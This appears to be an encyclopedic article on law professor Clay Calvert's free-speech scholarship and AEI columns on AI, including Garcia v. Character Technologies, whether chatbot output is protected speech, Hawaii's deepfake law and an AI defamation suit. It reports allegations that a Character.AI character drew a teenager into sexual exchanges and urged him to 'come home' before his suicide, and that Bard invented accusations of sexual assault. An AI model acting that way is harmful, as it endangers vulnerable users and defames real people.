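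Calvert knew that the incitement test had its own problems. In *First Amendment Envelope Pushers*, also from 2019, he used a lawsuit against Donald Trump to show how difficult it is to prove intent from circumstantial evidence. That difficulty would also arise in suicide cases under the test. Newman cites his suicide article for the facts of the case and the elements of manslaughter, not for its proposal. In AEI's *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death*, Calvert later applied the test to a suit over a chatbot.

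### Troll storms

Carter spoke to one person, who then harmed himself. In *Troll Storms and Tort Liability for Speech Urging Action by Others* (2020), Calvert considered a speaker who urges a crowd to harm somebody else. Andrew Anglin published the neo-Nazi website *Daily Stormer*. In December 2016 he sided with the mother of the white nationalist Richard Spencer in her dispute with Tanya Gersh, a Jewish real estate agent in Whitefish, Montana. Anglin posted contact details for Gersh, her husband and her twelve-year-old son and called for "an old fashioned Troll Storm." Hundreds of hateful and threatening messages followed.

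Gersh sued Anglin for invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not claim that his posts were incitement, so the question was whether he could owe damages for what his readers did when his own words fell outside the categories of unprotected speech. In 2018 Judge Dana Christensen let the case proceed because Gersh had plausibly alleged that the posts concerned a private matter. Anglin then stopped defending himself, and the judge entered a default judgment of more than $14 million. A similar suit by Taylor Dumpson, the first Black woman to lead American University's student government, also ended in default, so neither case settled the law.

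The leading precedent was *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants in the 1960s, and the merchants sued. Charles Evers, an organizer, had allegedly told a crowd "we're gonna break your damn neck" if they shopped at the boycotted stores. The Supreme Court refused to hold him liable for other people's acts. It said a speaker could be liable if he "authorized, directed, or ratified specific tortious activity," but it found no evidence of this beyond the speeches. Christensen could point to more in Anglin's case, because Anglin had supplied addresses and sample messages and discussed the trolling with his readers.

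Calvert thought a test from before the internet needed a supplement, and he looked for one in the difference between ideas and instructions. In two cases, the speaker had told people what to do and where to go. In 1975 the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable after a teenager, racing to find a disc jockey who was giving away money, forced another car off the road and killed its driver. In 2018 a federal judge let a jury hear a negligence claim against the singer Gwen Stefani, who had invited a concert audience to move closer to the stage, after a fan broke her leg in the rush.

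Calvert built a two-step rule from these cases. A court would first ask whether the speech directly relates to a matter of public concern or significantly serves a First Amendment value such as self-government. If it does neither, ordinary tort law applies. If it does either, the speaker is protected unless there is clear and convincing evidence of one of two things. The first is authorization, direction or ratification under *Claiborne Hardware*. The second, which is new, is that the speaker, in at least two messages within a short period, urged people to take specific and immediate action against an identifiable person and gave them detailed instructions. Calls to harass Gersh that included her phone number could qualify, but calls to harass Jews in general would not.

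Anglin would probably lose at either step. If his posts were private abuse, he would get no special protection, and if they touched on public issues, his instructions would still expose him to liability. Calvert included the second step because he feared that speakers would add some politics to a personal attack to win immunity. He also conceded in Anglin's favor that his readers had time to think before they picked up the phone, while Stefani's fans had to move at once to get a better place.

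The two-message requirement is the weakest part of the rule, because one post with a home address can reach a million readers and a careful troll would learn to post only once. Calvert accepted this weakness to protect people who make a single rash statement, and *Claiborne Hardware* would still apply to some of the others who post once.

Some scholars object more broadly that constitutional law has already taken over too much of tort law. *First Amendment Imperialism and the Constitutionalization of Tort Liability* says the First Amendment has been "expanding its empire" for decades, and Calvert was asking for another federal rule to limit state tort claims. His first step partly answers this criticism because it leaves purely private harassment to the states. It also requires judges to decide which speech is valuable, giving them the same discretion he wanted them to have in choosing a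 level of scrutiny.

### Fake news and revenge pornography

Calvert was more skeptical of regulation when the harm was diffuse. After the 2016 presidential election, many people worried that invented news stories had misled voters. In "Fake News, Free Speech & the Third-Person Effect: I'm No Fool, But Others Are" (2017), he drew on a finding from communication research, his doctoral field. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison had proposed in 1983 that people think the media influence others more than themselves. Later researchers found this pattern for many kinds of content, and found that people who see a large gap between the media's influence on themselves and on others are often more willing to support censorship.

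This matters in court because the government has to prove harm. In *United States v. Alvarez*, which concerned a man who lied about a medal, the justices required a "direct causal link" between a restriction and the injury it is supposed to prevent, as they had in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. A survey in which most people say that fake news fools their neighbors shows only what people believe about their neighbors, so a legislature that relied on it to prove harm would have a weak case.

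The third-person effect can't show that fake news is harmless, though. The gap may arise because people overestimate the effect on others, or because they underestimate the effect on themselves, in which case the problem is worse than they think.

The law professor Tim Wu raises a more basic difficulty by asking whether a First Amendment built to stop government censorship can cope with newer methods of controlling speech, such as troll armies and floods of propaganda. These can drown out a speaker even if nobody believes them, so evidence about who is fooled does not capture all of the harm. But the remedies Wu considers include better social norms and journalistic ethics for platforms, neither of which would require courts to relax their tests for censorship. He also suggests asking when political leaders should be responsible for encouraging private attacks on speakers, which would restrain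 the government further. Calvert's caution about banning false news is compatible with Wu's concerns and these proposals.

Revenge pornography differs in that the victim is a particular person and the harm is easy to trace. Counterspeech is useless against it because a genuine photograph contains no falsehood to correct. Calvert's "Revenge Porn and Freedom of Expression" appeared in 2014, when states were beginning to pass criminal laws against it. Its subtitle calls such images an "Online Weapon of Emotional and Reputational Destruction." Early laws were narrow. California's, from October 2013, required intent to cause serious emotional distress and did not at first cover pictures that victims had taken of themselves.

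After the wrestler Hulk Hogan won a large verdict against the website Gawker for publishing part of a sex tape, Calvert argued in 2017 that the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress, a "forgotten cause of action" in the case, could help victims of revenge pornography. In most states, the tort requires extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress. The Supreme Court also requires public figures who sue over a publication such as a satire to prove a false statement made with actual malice. That rule makes little sense for a real recording, which may cause severe distress because it is true.

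By 2020, in *Lockboxes*, Calvert was recommending Breyer's approach for the criminal statutes. The highest courts of Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana have all upheld revenge pornography laws under strict scrutiny. They found that the states had a compelling interest in privacy and had written their laws narrowly enough. These rulings, the first of which predates his article, give some reason to doubt that courts need a new method to protect victims. Calvert's approach would still have an advantage if judges reached these results by quietly weakening strict scrutiny, because prosecutors could then use the weaker version to defend laws restricting more important speech.

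## Writing on technology and AI at the American Enterprise Institute, since 2023

Since June 2023 Calvert has written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favors free markets and limited government. AEI takes no official positions, so its scholars speak for themselves. Calvert is a nonresident senior fellow in technology policy, meaning he is affiliated with the institute but not based at its offices. He mostly writes short columns on new cases and laws for its blog, AEIdeas. According to his 2026 speaker biography for the NAB Show, a broadcasting convention, he has written more than 135 of them, or close to one a week. Most of the recent ones take about four minutes to read, so they have little room for the objections he used to work through in law reviews.

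### Judges and language models

Some of his early columns on AI were about judges who use it. In May 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta suggested that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. The case concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping." In *The Judiciary and Generative AI* (2024), Calvert called Newsom's concurring opinion "witty, well-reasoned."

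Newsom tried again that September, in the case of an armed robber who got a longer sentence for having "physically restrained" a cashier he never touched. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The answers varied a little in wording but not in substance, and he thought a survey of millions of Americans would probably show similar variation. In *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* (2024), Calvert found Newsom's willingness to experiment impressive. He returned to the subject in an AEI report in 2025.

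Thirty similar answers show that the models are consistent, but they could all share a mistake because they learned from much of the same text. Nobody had conducted the survey with which Newsom was comparing them. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. Their criticism applies most strongly to people who want models to decide whole cases, whereas Newsom proposed only that judges consider the answers alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation.

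### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court that October. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, her lawyers call the case the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI characters. Google, which had licensed the company's technology, was also a defendant. According to the complaint, Setzer became dependent on the service and fell in love with a character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Many of their exchanges were sexual, and he grew anxious and depressed. Shortly before his death, the character asked him to "come home" to it. Garcia's claims included negligence, defective design and failure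 to warn.

Calvert wrote about the suit within a month in AEI's *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death*. He expected the company to rely on the First Amendment, because courts had applied the incitement test when families blamed deaths on an Ozzy Osbourne song and a *Hustler* article. Under that test, Garcia would have to prove that the defendants intended her son to kill himself, which Calvert thought highly unlikely. She would also need to prove that using the service was likely to result in suicide. The company could respond that thousands of minors apparently used it and only one had died.

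Calvert had proposed the same test for people who urge others to kill themselves, but nobody at a chatbot company chooses the words that a particular user will read. There is usually no intent for a plaintiff to prove, and the company then wins however careless it was. The figure of one death among thousands of users doesn't settle whether a death was likely, because a reply that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone who has just mentioned suicide.

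On the day Garcia sued, the company described safety measures it had added in the previous six months, including a pop-up that sends users who mention suicide to a crisis line. Calvert called the steps "laudable" but too late for Setzer, who had died before any of them were introduced. He urged AI companies to look for risks before they release a product, especially one that minors will use. His legal argument works against this advice to some extent, since a company that can defeat negligence suits has less financial reason to be careful.

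In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. Calvert discussed three of its arguments in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025). The company argued that the suit targeted expressive content, which the First Amendment presumptively protects from liability. It also argued that product liability law covers products, not services or ideas, a defense that had worked for social media companies in California state courts. Calvert focused most on the third argument, that a victory for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the characters interact with people, which would affect every other user. The argument was also tactically useful because a judge could accept it without deciding whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking.

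Judge Anne Conway let the suit proceed in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech." AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* stressed that the ruling stood "at least for now," and Conway could have reconsidered it after the two sides exchanged evidence. But the free speech group FIRE points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that the company had no automatic right to appeal at that stage. FIRE also considered Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory.

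Daniel Lyons, a colleague of Calvert's at AEI, writes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that the case later settled without a definitive answer.

### Is chatbot output speech?

Calvert criticized Conway's ruling a month later in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Conway had relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media platforms. Barrett had asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice of its own when an algorithm picks posts for users, or when an AI tool decides which posts are hateful and removes them. Calvert objected that those questions concern editing other people's posts, whereas Character.AI generates new text.

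His second objection was that Conway had answered the wrong question. She had already agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Calvert argued that if the case depended on the users' right to receive speech, doubts about the company's editorial choices were irrelevant.

He relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case in which he had filed a brief, to argue that chatbot output is speech. The Court protected games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue, and chatbot characters do that too. Justice Scalia also rejected the argument that interactive works are different, noting that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books have long decided how the plot turns out. Calvert added that algorithms already control how characters in games respond to players.

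Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). When an AI system produces text, he argues, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The system has no rights. Its developers have built it to produce almost anything, including ideas they have never considered and would reject. And a user who asks a question is not the author of the answer, just as they would not be if a person had replied.

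Salib's argument exposes a weakness in the comparison with games. Someone wrote every page of a choose-your-own-adventure book, and the reader only chooses among them. Designers of traditional games write the dialogue and the rules for using it. No one at Character Technologies wrote or approved what the character told Setzer. Lyons replies that courts have never required a human author and have protected corporate, anonymous and fictional speech. But people create all three kinds of speech, even if the audience doesn't know who those people are.

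The right to receive speech is a better answer to Salib. Lyons, who credits Calvert on this point, cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The recipients won because of their own rights, so the outcome did not depend on the sender's. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis or a lease has a similar interest in receiving the reply, regardless of who or what wrote it.

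Salib accepts that listeners have some protection, but he thinks it is weaker than a speaker's and would let the government regulate AI output under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much evidence and precision courts should require from lawmakers. At a September 2026 panel, transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that it would be wrong to treat everything or nothing as speech.

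Calvert's listener argument is strongest against a law that keeps information from adults who ask for it. It fit *Garcia* less well, because there the company invoked its users' rights against the family of a user who had died. Other users had an interest in keeping the characters as they were, but damages for failing to warn parents, for example, would not have required the company to remove any dialogue.

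### Political deepfakes and Hawaii's Act 191

A human speaker is easier to find with deepfakes, since somebody decides to make and post the image. Calvert's column *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) is about Act 191, a Hawaii law that Governor Josh Green signed in 2024. From February of each election year until the general election, the law prohibited people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk that it would hurt a candidate's reputation or chances, or change how people voted.

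The ban covered communications made with AI or other digital technology that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure and showed someone saying or doing something that never happened. The communication also had to be convincing enough for a reasonable viewer to believe it. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could groups representing voters who were likely to be deceived. Broadcasters and online platforms were mostly exempt.

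Speakers could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. On an image, the disclaimer's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text, which would distract from the joke in a meme.

*The Babylon Bee*, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers, sued before the state could enforce the law against them. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat, and of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." The state said satire was safe because no reasonable viewer would believe it. But people had mistaken the *Bee*'s stories for news before, and the law had no exception for satire. The Motion Picture Association had asked for one, but the legislature did not add it, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state's satire censorship law* (2026), a statement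 from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Judge Shanlyn Park of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked the law on January 30, 2026, in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Because the law singled out speech about candidates and ballot measures, it was content-based and had to pass strict scrutiny. Park agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections from deepfakes, but held that the law was not narrowly tailored. The state could answer fakes with accurate information, keep a public database of them or teach voters to recognize them. It could also use its laws on defamation and election fraud, which already covered false information about when and where to vote. Park also found the law too vague and too broad. The state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw.

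Calvert concluded that legislators should take narrow tailoring seriously, and he emphasized counterspeech and education as alternatives to a ban. He also concluded that they should leave room for satire, relying on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement depicting the Reverend Jerry Falwell in a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse.

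*Hustler* supports the column's argument less than the column implies. The jury in that case found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact, while Act 191 covered only media that a reasonable viewer would believe. The decision also let public figures recover damages for false statements of fact made with actual malice. A legislature could therefore protect obvious parody and still punish a realistic recording that its maker knows is fake and presents as real.

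Hawaii's best argument was that counterspeech may come too late. Its expert testified that deepfakes are highly realistic, stay in people's memories and spread too quickly for a correction to catch up. A fake recording released the night before an election may leave no time for counterspeech to work. Another expert for the state cited studies in which deepfakes reduced trust in news on social media and could lead people to dismiss real evidence. If so, even a successful correction may leave voters more doubtful about genuine recordings.

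The plaintiffs' expert replied that written falsehoods also spread quickly and persist, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces how widely people share them. Park sided with the plaintiffs but gave little explanation. She wrote that counterspeech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative," without saying how it would work in the last hours of a campaign. She had stronger grounds on education. The state's expert agreed that it would help and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban, but a state can't restrict speech just to save money.

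Her strongest reasons were the law's breadth and the state's failure to show that existing laws were inadequate. Calvert's column mentions neither the private messages nor the existing laws. A better-drafted statute could avoid the problems she found, for example by covering only the last days before an election, requiring proof that the speaker knew the recording was fake and meant people to believe it, and allowing a small label. Such a law would still face strict scrutiny, but it would be much harder to argue that counterspeech is enough.

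There are no reports that Hawaii has appealed. California has appealed after losing to the *Bee* over a similar law, and the Ninth Circuit's decision will bind federal judges in Hawaii too. FIRE and another advocacy group, TechFreedom, supported the *Bee* in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

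### Columns from autumn 2026

By September 2026 Calvert was writing about a larger group of AI lawsuits, including one that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Calvert wrote that the suit probably gave other plaintiffs a playbook and pointed lawmakers to alleged problems they might prohibit by statute. He thought the suit was important whether or not Florida won. Such a statute could force courts to decide the question that *Garcia* left open.

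Two weeks later, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discussed a libel suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck says Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the case go forward in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

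Calvert was interested in Starbuck's theory of actual malice, which is hard to prove when no employee wrote the statement. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had gathered evidence. Its obvious weakness is that it relies on the chatbot's statements about Google, even though Starbuck insists that the chatbot made up its statements about him. He would have a more conventional case if he could show that Google learned the statements were false and did nothing to stop them.

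The next day Calvert defended Anthropic, the developer of Claude, against the government. In late August a federal judge had ruled for the company against Pete Hegseth and the Department of War. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026) criticizes officials who make flimsy claims that a business threatens national security and then attack it on social media.

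In October Calvert returned to *Brown* in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (2026). He called Scalia's 15-year-old opinion a "formidable bulwark" against lawmakers and litigants who want weaker First Amendment protection for new communications technologies. That protection is less secure than the vote in *Brown* suggests, because a lawyer suing a chatbot company can apply Justice Alito's doubts about interactive games to a chatbot character that replies to users.

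Calvert's column of November 23, *It's Time to Educate the Public About the First Amendment Rights* (2026), responds to a Pew Research Center survey that found public misconceptions about what the First Amendment guarantees to social media platforms. He wants the states to correct these misconceptions through education, a remedy he had also recommended to Hawaii.
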